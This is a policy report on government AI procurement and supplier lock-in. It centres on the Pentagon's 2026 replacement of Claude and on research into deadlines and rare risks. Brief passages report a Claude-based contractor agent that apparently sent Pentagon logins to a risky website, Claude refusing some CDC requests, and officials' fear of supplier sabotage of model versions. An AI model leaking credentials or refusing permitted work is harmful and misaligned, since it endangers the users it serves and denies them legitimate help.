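- **Instructions.** Staff have to retest their prompts on any new model. That is quick if the agency has kept a set of past cases with correct answers, and slow if it hasn't.
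- **Further training.** Lu and colleagues describe governments that license a company's model and train it on their own files. The files can go to another supplier, but the trained model can't, so the agency would have to pay for the training again.
- **Security approvals.** Officials approve a particular service for particular data. A new supplier has to go through the process from the start, however little the agency used the old one. In Greenstein's terms this is a one-off cost that comes with the first purchase.
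- **Habit.** Staff learn which jobs a model does well and which of its answers to check. They have to learn this afresh with a new model, and will miss some of its mistakes while they do.

Connected data can be a fifth tie to a supplier, depending on where the agency stores it. If the agency loads its records into the supplier's own storage and search tools, it would have to move them to change supplier, as a cloud customer would. SkillsFuture Singapore keeps its case records in its own database, so it could connect another model without moving them.

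A contract can keep an agency with a supplier even when the technology would let it switch. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. Some ran for a decade or more, far longer than most models last. About 77 per cent of the provisions were boilerplate. States also often adopt terms that another state has negotiated, which saves time. Like Arthur's buyers, they are following a leader, but here a single negotiation can tie many governments to one supplier at once.

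So far, firms have found it easier to change models than clouds. Lindy moved all its work to another model at once, and Coinbase changed the default model for every engineer. Few cloud customers of any size could do the equivalent. But Lindy and Coinbase are technology companies that wrote their own software, and they volunteered their stories. Most of the firms in Ramp's figures on open and Chinese models had added a supplier without dropping one.

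Governments have made less progress in changing suppliers. In 2026 the Pentagon allowed six months to replace Claude, whereas a startup like Lindy can switch models in software. French intelligence expects to need even longer to leave Palantir, but Palantir's product organises an agency's data, so replacing it is more like changing cloud provider than changing model. The agencies probably take longer than Lindy mostly because of what surrounds the models, especially approvals and connected systems.

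Greenstein's findings on IBM customers suggest that an agency should consider changing supplier when staying would also mean redoing work. Those customers were freest to choose when IBM's own new machines would have forced them to rewrite their programs anyway. An agency is in a similar position whenever its AI supplier retires a model, because it has to revise and retest its instructions even if it stays. If it invites rival bids a few months before each retirement, the extra work of changing supplier is mainly the new approval and some retraining of staff. Most of the projects in Kim's study did not start early, but the agency has to, because once the old model has shut down, the quickest course is usually to take whatever the same supplier offers next.

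## How the Pentagon replaced Claude in 2026

Claude still worked and had no retirement date when Hegseth gave US Department of War officials six months to remove it. Staff were using it in classified systems, and the removal took about seven months. Anthropic sued in two courts, so the public knows far more about this change of supplier than it usually learns about a defence contract.

### From purchase to dependence

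American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top secret projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200m. Neither side disputes these facts, which appear in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling on one half of the dispute.

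Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, has since said the Pentagon relied on a single model. He apparently meant its classified systems, because GenAI.mil, the department's portal for unclassified work, ran on Google's Gemini. The long vetting may help explain the dependence. If rivals needed similar vetting, the department could not quickly add one after falling out with Anthropic.

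### What they disagreed about

Anthropic gave the department looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department demanded a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth then ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

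Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law did not resolve his concern. He also thought Claude was not reliable enough for use in weapons, where a mistake could be so grave. He told Michael that he was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

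The department cared most about who decides how it uses AI. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had expected in December 2025 that officials would call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

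The phone call is the department's best argument, since a commander cannot wait for a company's permission during an operation. But the two limits existed only in the contract. Lin found that Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the limits. A commander who crossed one would have risked a legal dispute, but Claude would have kept working.

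In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

The department had bought Claude with both limits in place, and before March 2026 it had never recorded them as a security risk. In the simple model, known limits like these lower *a*, but the department now counted them in *h*.

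### The ban and the deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei refused on 26 February.

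The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and other heavy users six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. His own lawyers later conceded that he had no legal basis for the ban on contractors. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

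The department's chief information officer then issued a memorandum giving officials 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Lin dates it to 5 March and the Washington court dates it to 6 March, so the deadline falls at the start of September.

Civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster than the Pentagon, and had probably built less on it. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it within a week. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told staff to find out what depended on it, which suggests that it had not planned an exit.

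### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. The company challenged one designation in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to that court.

On 26 March Lin suspended the California designation and Trump's order while she considered the case. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The court did not want to supervise how the department "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department could therefore keep removing Claude under one law even though Lin had blocked it from using the other.

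| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system or maliciously subvert it | Manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes, Lin held | No, the majority held |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

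Lin held that Congress wrote section 3252 to stop hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had openly disputed a contract. By then the department had stopped arguing that the company could interfere with a model already in use. It now feared that Anthropic might sabotage a future version before delivering it. Lin replied that many suppliers could do that if they wanted to.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas read the 2018 law more broadly. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the department cannot use an old version forever. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so the two rulings are compatible on this point.

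The judges also interpreted the same events differently, which the wording of the two laws cannot explain. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, while Katsas found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Lin saw no sign that Hegseth had seriously considered milder measures, but Katsas accepted that Hegseth wanted "a clean break" because examining every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and uncertain.

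Katsas has a point about the refusal, because the dispute began with the contract and the department had objected to its terms for months. But Michael's email of 4 March is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The department also singled out Anthropic for a weakness that every supplier shares. At a hearing in May, Neomi Rao, another judge in the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and that is equally true of the models that replaced Claude.

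Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law covered deception and did not apply to a contractor that honestly enforced its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Neither ruling is final. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former defence secretary Leon Panetta and several former national security officials supported the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the judges to agree to it, because since 2018 they have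 reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The case was still open in mid-November, and the government had also appealed against Lin's March order.

In the meantime, the Washington designation stands. Anthropic says it has cost the company billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### How long the exit took

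In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements in classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August, at the very end of the six months (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), in the Spanish newspaper Qué!, complained that nobody had explained why the department was more than a month late. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드'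 퇴출* (2026), inews24's Korean summary of the BBC's story, attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

Michael's estimate fits the final date. If officials had worked at an even pace from 5 March and reached 90 per cent on 10 September, they would have moved about 86 per cent by the deadline and finished around 1 October. But the estimate was a rough spoken figure from the man in charge of the policy, and it is unclear whether he was counting systems, users or contracts.

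The end date may also be less firm than it looks. At the end of October, *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a WIRED report that an AI agent built on Claude had run inside a Pentagon network for two months. The agent appears to have sent Pentagon logins to a risky website. Whenever those two months fell, officials can remove a product only where they know it is running, and contractors may have put it in places officials have not checked.

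Accounts differ on when the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that helps the military sort and analyse intelligence. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". The BBC named Maven as one of the systems that contained Claude, and blamed such systems for the delay. Tech Times described the department as still testing replacements in June. Michael could be right if Maven moved early in the summer and smaller systems held up the rest. But that would be surprising, because Maven was one of the best-known uses of Claude and presumably one of the hardest to change. Nobody has published a date for the switch.

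Michael, who had good reason to praise the replacements, said that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. Another official, speaking anonymously, pays for Claude at home and said that 20 minutes there achieves as much as four hours on government systems. This is not a fair comparison of the models, because the official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to email. Much of the gap comes from the department's restrictions and might have remained if GenAI.mil had offered Claude.

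The soldiers were also comparing newer models with whichever version of Claude they had used before. The department has not published a fair test, which would give the current models the same tasks under the same restrictions. The available evidence suggests only that the replacements were good enough to use.

### The agencies that wanted Anthropic's newest model

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other officials were trying to get Mythos, the model for defensive security work that Anthropic had announced on 7 April. According to press reports that Lin cited, the White House budget office was preparing rules that would let agencies use it. The National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had already begun using it, though NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's products weeks earlier.

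NASA could reverse its decision because Lin had suspended Trump's order in March. The NSA's choice is odder, since the agency is part of the department that had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. Lin treated the government's interest in Mythos as evidence that it did not believe its own warning. The department's order covered all of its systems and networks, which weakens the possible defense that a tool for checking code is less dangerous than a model inside a weapons system.

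The simpler explanation is that Mythos was better at the job than anything else the agencies could get, so its value outweighed the quarrel. The June export order later cut off the NSA too.

### What the three views predicted

The argument for buying the most capable system now and dealing with political trouble later largely held. The department used Claude Gov for well over a year, and when the relationship failed it found other suppliers. Michael said the change had "been great". But the exit took about a month longer than planned, even with the president's backing and a war in progress, and it was nothing like the quick swapping of parts that Hegseth had ordered in January. The trouble also came, unexpectedly, from the buyer's own leaders, who decided to ban Claude. Anthropic had not withdrawn it, and the company's limits were the ones the department had accepted at the start.

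The case for excluding untrusted suppliers rests on what a supplier could do in a crisis. The department came close to testing this when it kept Claude in classified systems for seven months, during a military conflict, after publicly calling its maker a traitor. Nobody has publicly reported any sabotage. Like any short clean record, this is only weak evidence against the department's stated fear. It has hardly any bearing on Gilding's argument, which concerns a foreign state that can give a company orders. The department's conduct did not fit its stated fear either, since people who truly believed a supplier might poison their software would not offer it a new contract the next day.

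Events best supported the case for using several suppliers. Its supporters had predicted that a buyer with one source would struggle to leave, and Michael agreed, calling it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". He said this would have been a mistake even without the quarrel with Anthropic, because any single supplier might fall behind its rivals. If officials had approved a second model for classified work in 2025, they could have spent the six months moving systems without also having to test replacements.

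The Pentagon now has several models, but it is still unproven that this solves the problem. The models all come from American companies subject to the same government and, if the Washington ruling stands, the same threat of designation. That matters little to the Pentagon, which makes the threats, but much more to a foreign ministry that copies its list of suppliers. The Pentagon could test how easily it can now change models by moving a working system such as Maven from ChatGPT to Gemini and back, and timing the switches.

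## What a deadline does to the quality of a choice

The Pentagon gave officials six months to replace Claude, so they had to test and approve its successors quickly. Many AI buyers face similar deadlines, and people often assume that time pressure makes them reckless. Psychologists and economists have tested that assumption by giving volunteers a few seconds to choose between gambles. Other researchers have studied what American agencies buy in the days before their budgets expire.

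### Gambles against the clock

Ben Zur and Breznitz (1981), in *The effect of time pressure on risky choice behavior*, gave 36 people pairs of gambles and allowed them 8, 16 or 32 seconds to choose. The gambles in each pair paid the same on average, but one was riskier. People with only 8 seconds took fewer risks. Participants could look up each amount and probability separately, and those with 8 seconds spent more of their time on what they might lose, while those with 32 seconds preferred to look at what they might win.

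If officials behave the same way, those in a hurry would dwell on the risk of spying, neglect what the more capable system could do, and so tend to favour the trusted supplier.

Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013) later found, in *Tempus fugit*, that time pressure left people's attitude to risky gains unchanged but made them more cautious about losses. Their 2011 working paper describes the first of two experiments, with 176 students in Amsterdam. Some had four seconds for each choice, while others had a minute but usually took about six seconds.

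When the students chose between a sure gain and a gamble worth the same on average, they took the sure gain in about 74 per cent of unhurried choices and 72 per cent of hurried ones. When they chose between a sure loss and a gamble on a loss, time pressure raised the share choosing the sure loss from 47 per cent to 60 per cent.

Time pressure had a stranger effect when a gamble mixed gains and losses. In one choice, students could take a gamble that always paid €2 or €4, or one with a 75 per cent chance of winning €8 and a 25 per cent chance of losing €6. The second is worth more on average, but hurried students avoided gambles like it about 17 percentage points more often than unhurried ones. In another, they could take a gamble that always lost €11 or €14, or one with a 15 per cent chance of winning €8 and an 85 per cent chance of losing €17. The second is worse on average, but hurried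 students chose gambles like it about 25 points more often.

Kocher and colleagues suggest that hurried people focus on their chance of avoiding a loss. The safe option guarantees this in the first choice, but only the bad gamble makes it possible in the second.

Two hurried agencies could therefore judge the same political risk differently. One whose present system works might reject a risky supplier because it has something to lose, while one whose system is failing might choose the same supplier because every safe option looks like a loss.

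*The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. Some people had at most seven seconds to choose, and others had to wait seven or twenty seconds. Hurried people gambled less often than those who waited when they stood to gain (61 per cent of choices, compared with 67 per cent) and more often when they stood to lose (53 per cent, compared with 46 per cent). The result for losses held in all four experiments, but the last experiment found no difference for gains.

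The finding on losses is the opposite of Kocher's, partly because of the comparison group. The last experiment also included people who could take as long as they liked. They gambled on losses in 45 per cent of choices, the same as people given a seven-second limit, while people who had to wait did so in 40 per cent. The difference therefore came from making people wait.

| Experiment | Hurried group | Comparison group | Gains | Losses |
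|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kocher and colleagues, first experiment | 4 seconds | One minute | No change | Hurried people more cautious |
| Kirchler and colleagues, all four | 7 seconds | Forced wait | Hurried people more cautious | Hurried people gambled more |
| Kirchler and colleagues, last one | 7 seconds | No limit | Hurried people perhaps slightly more cautious | No change |

Kirchler and colleagues also point to the rival study's shorter time limit and smaller samples. A four-second limit may affect choices in a way that a seven-second limit does not.

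Even taken together, studies do not settle whether time pressure makes people take more risks. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2024) combined 213 results from 83 papers, covering 65,574 people. Time pressure increased people's taste for risk in 38.5 per cent of the results and reduced it in 61.5 per cent. The direction depended partly on how researchers created the pressure. Studies that compared a time limit with no limit found more risk-taking than studies that compared a tight limit with a looser one.

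Framing a choice as a loss generally made hurried people more cautious, but culture seems to matter too. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, Consumer Researcher's summary of the analysis, reports that hurried people in countries such as India gamble to escape losses, while those in countries such as the United States do the reverse. Yet Kirchler's American volunteers gambled more on losses when hurried. Nobody could confidently predict from this research whether a rushed ministry would favour or avoid the risky supplier.

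There is better evidence that hurried people make more mistakes. In Kirchler's experiments, between 17 and 29 per cent of hurried people gave answers that contradicted each other, compared with between 3 and 15 per cent of those who had to wait. Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021) found that volunteers chose riskier gambles under time pressure, but when they modelled the choices, they attributed this to less consistent decisions rather than a systematic change in taste. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018) randomly varied what it cost people to spend time on a decision and found that more time led to fewer errors.

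*Risk, time pressure, and selection effects*, another experimental study, found that people varied widely in how well they coped with time pressure, and that measures of thinking ability helped to predict who would keep to their strategy. A laboratory average may therefore be a poor guide to how one experienced purchasing official would cope.

Mistakes like these go in both directions, so a manager cannot correct for them by telling staff to be bolder or more careful. It would help more if staff wrote the choice down in two ways, first with the risky system bringing in an extra £1m a month, then with the trusted alternative costing £1m a month. If their preference changes with the wording, they haven't yet weighed the suppliers.

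### Urgent work before important work

A deadline also affects what people work on. Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018), in *The Mere Urgency Effect*, studied why people choose urgent tasks over more valuable ones. Urgent tasks are often easier and pay off sooner, which can be good reasons to choose them, so the researchers looked for cases where those reasons did not apply.

Press Herald describes one experiment with 124 people, who could earn either three or five chocolates for writing product reviews. Almost everyone chose five. The researchers then told another group that the three-chocolate task would expire in ten minutes and the five-chocolate task in 24 hours, and 31 per cent chose the three-chocolate task. Without the deadlines, about 13 per cent chose it, according to a marketing newsletter, Why We Buy's *Mere Urgency Effect*.

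Most people still chose the better reward, and the others gave up only two chocolates. But the same preference for tasks with deadlines could lead a hurried buyer to neglect its exit plan, which usually has no deadline.

Setting the exit plan's deadline three years away might make things worse. Medical Xpress (2018) reports on a second paper by the same Johns Hopkins researcher, in which a distant deadline made a task seem harder, and people put it off longer and were more likely to give up. An agency that wants an exit plan should therefore make it due within weeks, while people are still paying attention to the contract.

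### The last week of September

A bad choice in these experiments cost a few euros at most. The economists Liebman and Mahoney studied choices with more money at stake. Most American agencies' budgets expire on 30 September, and the two used the surge in spending during the last week to look for a fall in quality.

The study covered 686 large federal IT projects, worth $130bn, that a government website called the IT Dashboard was rating in March 2010. Each project had a score from 0 to 10 based on its cost, its schedule and the opinion of the agency's chief information officer. Projects scoring below 4 made up 49 per cent of spending on projects that began in the last week of a budget year, compared with 9 per cent for projects that began in the rest of the year. A few very large low-scoring projects account for much of that gap. If every project counts equally, 10.6 per cent of last-week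 projects had low scores, compared with 5.7 per cent of the others.

The design works because the end of the budget year has nothing to do with when an agency needs a computer system. But projects signed in September could differ from the rest in other ways, so Liebman and Mahoney checked several explanations:

- **Different kinds of project.** They compared projects from the same year and agency and of the same type, and the fall in quality remained.
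- **Worse officials.** Weak purchasing staff might also be the ones who leave everything until September. The fall was about as large when the economists compared projects from the same purchasing office, although they could identify the office for only 41 per cent of projects.
- **Biased ratings.** Information officers might mark down projects that they remember someone rushing. Officers who had joined the agency recently gave similarly low scores.

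The Justice Department can carry unspent IT money forward and has no year-end rush. Only one of its 15 rated projects began in the last week of a budget year, so its projects are little help in judging quality.

Liebman and Mahoney say their data cannot separate two effects of an expiring budget. Officials have less time for each purchase, and they also spend leftover money on projects they had not thought important enough to start in June. A buyer needs to know which effect is larger, because hurry can spoil a good project, but a low-priority project would have been a poor choice even with more time.

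Contract records show some signs of haste. The economists examined 14.6 million contracts from 2004 to 2009 and found that competitions in the last week of the fiscal year were more likely to attract only one bidder. The share of spending that went to single-bidder competitions rose by 1.7 percentage points, from a usual level of about 20 per cent. Officials also used slightly more contracts that pay by the hour, which they often choose when they have no time to specify exactly what they want.

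Hurried officials used fewer contracts that promise to cover whatever the supplier spends, because those need extra approvals that are hard to get in September. They seem to have avoided whatever took time, which in this case reduced the government's risk.

A former purchasing officer on the West Coast said that at 9 p.m. every 30 September, when the budget year had just ended in the east, colleagues there would call to ask whether he could spend money in his remaining three hours. Consistent with his account, spending on contracts below $100,000 was 75 per cent higher in the Pacific time zone on the last day of the budget year. Larger contracts, which received more oversight, showed no such rise.

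The finding on quality is less secure than the finding on timing. Last-week projects were no more likely to run late or over budget, and the whole difference in quality came from the information officers' opinions. Liebman and Mahoney trust those opinions more than the schedule and budget measures because agencies can reset their targets after missing them. They also think they may have understated the problem, since agencies had probably cancelled some of the worst projects before the website began rating them.

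Fichtner and Albanese (2018), in *Year-End Federal Spending and Government Waste*, found no such drop in later data. They looked at 208 federal IT projects from 2014 to 2017, 57 of which began in the last month of a budget year. Information officers rated those projects 4.1 out of 5 on average and the others 3.9. Delays and cost overruns were almost unrelated to the time of year.

They used a simpler method, calculating correlations without allowing for differences between agencies or types of project. They also looked at the last month, although the worst of the rush comes in the last week. They give a reason to doubt both studies, which is that government auditors judged in 2016 that information officers had underestimated the risk in 19 of 25 defence IT programmes. Year-end purchases in the 2000s were probably worse on average, but how much worse is uncertain. Nobody seems to have made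 a similar comparison for AI contracts.

A government can also move a budget deadline. Liebman and Mahoney modelled an agency that saves for emergencies and then spends whatever is left. They estimated that letting agencies keep unspent money for one extra month would bring 41 per cent of the benefit of letting them keep it indefinitely, and four months would bring 90 per cent. The model assumes that officials do not procrastinate. If they do, a firm deadline helps by forcing them to finish projects they would otherwise delay.

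### What to finish before the clock starts

A buyer can do much of the slow work before it faces a deadline, because that work does not depend on which system it buys. The table lists checks that a deadline puts at risk. The evidence from year-end spending directly concerns the first two. A deadline is likely to weaken the others too, because they take time and an agency can often sign a contract without them.

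| Check | Why it takes time | What the buyer can do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing several bids | Suppliers need weeks to prepare them | Keep a list of suppliers that have already passed basic checks |
| Specifying exact needs | Technical staff and lawyers must agree | Draft standard clauses on data access, notice and leaving |
| Testing systems on the buyer's own work | Staff must find cases and mark the answers | Store a few hundred past cases with correct answers |
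| Approving a second supplier | Security vetting can take more than a year | Vet one before the first supplier causes trouble |
| Estimating the loss from a cut-off | Each department must work out what would stop | Make the estimate once and update it every year |

Some work can't be done in advance. Buyers can't test a model before its release or rehearse a switch away from a system that doesn't exist yet, and a check of a supplier's political position can be out of date within a week. A buyer that has already done everything else could use its limited time for these jobs. The Pentagon's 30-day rule for fielding new models would be much less dangerous for an agency with its test cases ready than for one that had to start collecting them.

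The simple model can be used to estimate the cost of checking late. Suppose an agency thinks a political event would be equally likely to cost it £60m or £300m. Over three years, the risky supplier would leave it £26.1m better off than the trusted alternative if the cost is £60m, and £13.5m worse off if it is £300m. If the agency buys the risky system without checking which figure is right, it can expect to gain £6.3m. If it checks first, it will buy the risky system only if the cost is £60m, and can expect to gain about £13m.

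The check is therefore worth about £6.75m. If the agency has no system while it checks, and a system is worth £5m a month, the check is worthwhile only if it takes less than about six weeks. If the agency had done the check a year earlier, it would have paid only for staff time. So an official who skips a two-month check under a real deadline may be right, even though the agency was wrong to leave the check so late.

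Having estimates ready may not be enough if people first see them under pressure. In Kocher's first experiment, half of the students saw the expected value of each gamble next to its button. This cut the share choosing the bad gambles with a small chance of a gain from 28 to 10 per cent among unhurried students, but only from 47 to 41 per cent among hurried ones. The experiment was too small to rule out chance as the reason for this difference in effect, but it suggests that staff should discuss the estimates before the deadline and agree what they would do at each level of loss.

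Buyers can also decide in advance what happens if nobody has time to decide. In four experiments, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, found that short decision times strengthened the effect of defaults under which something happens unless a person objects. An agency's purchasing rules could therefore require staff to rehearse a move to the second supplier within 60 days of signing, unless a named senior official cancels the rehearsal in writing. The rules could also make one year the standard length of any contract signed in a hurry, so that an official who wanted three years would have to argue for it.

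## Whether buyers give rare losses too little weight

Even an agency with a year to choose a supplier has to decide how much weight to give a small chance of a very large loss. The simple model multiplies the chance by the loss, but people seldom do this in their heads. Psychologists have found that people who read the odds of a rare event tend to give it too much weight, while people who rely on their own experience tend to give it too little. A buyer can learn about political risk either way, by reading an intelligence assessment or by using a supplier for ten years and seeing nothing go wrong.

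### Reading the odds and living with them

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 Israeli students choices between gambles for small sums of real money. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, because it loses 3.2 points on average.

Half the students read these odds on a screen, and 64 per cent of them took the certain loss. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons. They could press each one for free as often as they liked to see what it paid, and then chose one to play for money. Of this group, 28 per cent took the certain loss.

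Most of the students who sampled stopped early, after about seven presses of each button. All 12 who saw the big loss less often than its true odds implied went on to gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as those odds implied.

*The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice* (Hau, Pleskac and colleagues, 2008) repeated the experiment with 154 students, most of whom answered online. The table shows the choice above and its mirror image, in which the rare event is a win.

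| Option chosen | Experiment | Students who read the odds | Students who sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain loss of 3, not a 10% chance of losing 32 | Hertwig and colleagues | 64% | 28% |
| | Hau and colleagues | 37% | 11% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, not a certain gain of 3 | Hertwig and colleagues | 48% | 20% |
| | Hau and colleagues | 63% | 15% |

In every row, the rare event mattered less to the students who sampled than to those who read the odds. But most of Hau's students took the gamble that risked the loss even when they could read the odds. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is therefore stronger than the evidence that everyone who reads the odds exaggerates them.

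Later experiments have mostly found a smaller gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain and close to zero when both were risky. Choosing a supplier falls somewhere between these cases because trusted suppliers also fail, but it is closer to the first if the buyer thinks the trusted supplier carries almost no political risk.

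### Why ten quiet years mislead

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that Hertwig's students had weighed the evidence properly but had seen too few draws. Small samples usually leave out rare events. When Fox and Hadar repeated the method and asked students to estimate the odds they had seen, the estimates were very accurate.

The same arithmetic applies to a buyer. Suppose a political event has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. The chance that a buyer sees none in ten years is

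0.98¹⁰ = 0.82.

Of 1,000 such buyers, about 817 see no event, 167 see one and 16 see more. Together they see about 200 events, which gives the right rate. But no single buyer can get close to that rate from its own ten-year record, because the only estimates it can get are zero, 10 per cent, 20 per cent and so on.

Suppose also that the risky supplier is worth an extra £12m a year and the event would cost £300m. At the true rate, the expected loss is £6m a year, so buying is right. The 82 per cent of buyers whose records show no event do buy, but the rest refuse because they estimate a 10 per cent rate, which implies a loss of £30m a year. An exit plan that cut the damage to £100m would be worth up to £4m a year, but those who buy will pay nothing for it because they think the event does not happen.

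If Fox and Hadar are right, the remedy is to tell buyers the odds. Hau and colleagues replied that small samples explain only part of the gap. In their first study, students drew a median of 11 times and the gap averaged 27 points. When they paid students ten times as much, students drew about 33 times and the gap fell to 13 points. The gap was still about 15 points when everyone had to take a large fixed number of draws. Wulff and colleagues also found a gap in trials where people happened to see outcomes in nearly their true proportions. Wulff and colleagues agree that small samples are the largest cause, since people never saw at least one possible outcome in 36 per cent of trials.

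Yechiam, Barron and Erev (2005), in *The role of personal experience in contributing to different patterns of response*, describe an experiment in which students, who knew the odds throughout, lost a little money on each of 100 turns. The safer option almost always cost 2 agorot, less than half a US cent. The riskier one usually cost 1 agora but had a 0.5 per cent chance of costing 200. That probability is also the monthly hazard rate in the worked example. The two options cost nearly the same on average.

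Students who had to divide up all 100 turns in advance gave 42 per cent of them to the riskier option. Students who chose turn by turn, with the odds still on the screen, took it 69 per cent of the time. Four of them suffered the big loss, and all four still chose the riskier option more often than the safer one afterwards. Each group had only 24 students, and the difference was barely statistically significant. If it is real, buyers will give a written risk assessment less weight as months pass without a loss, even if they remember what it says.

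### Floods and near-misses

Homeowners make this kind of decision with far more money at stake. Research by the economist Howard Kunreuther and others, cited by Hau and colleagues, shows that people tend not to insure against rare, severe events unless the law requires it. More than two-thirds of American properties at risk of flooding have no flood insurance, according to estimates quoted in Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2024), *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households*.

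Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, followed American flood insurance policies for 18 years. After a large flood, the share of people insured in the affected communities rose by as much as 9 per cent and then steadily fell. After nine years he could no longer detect any effect. Premiums do not rise after a flood, and most communities have decades of flood records, so residents could have looked up nearly everything they learn from one more flood.

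Residents may forget a flood, or those who remember it may move away. Gallagher found some evidence for the second explanation, because flood insurance take-up fell back faster in communities with growing populations. An agency could likewise lose its experience of a supplier cut-off as the people who dealt with it change jobs.

The homeowners in Gallagher's study may not all have been making a mistake, since most of them would have paid 30 to 40 per cent more for insurance than the damage they could expect. *Flood risk and the U.S. housing market* adds that many households may wrongly expect the government to pay for enough of the repairs to make insurance unnecessary. An agency might also expect a rescue, with some reason, since Congress eventually covered the full approved cost of removing Huawei equipment for small American carriers.

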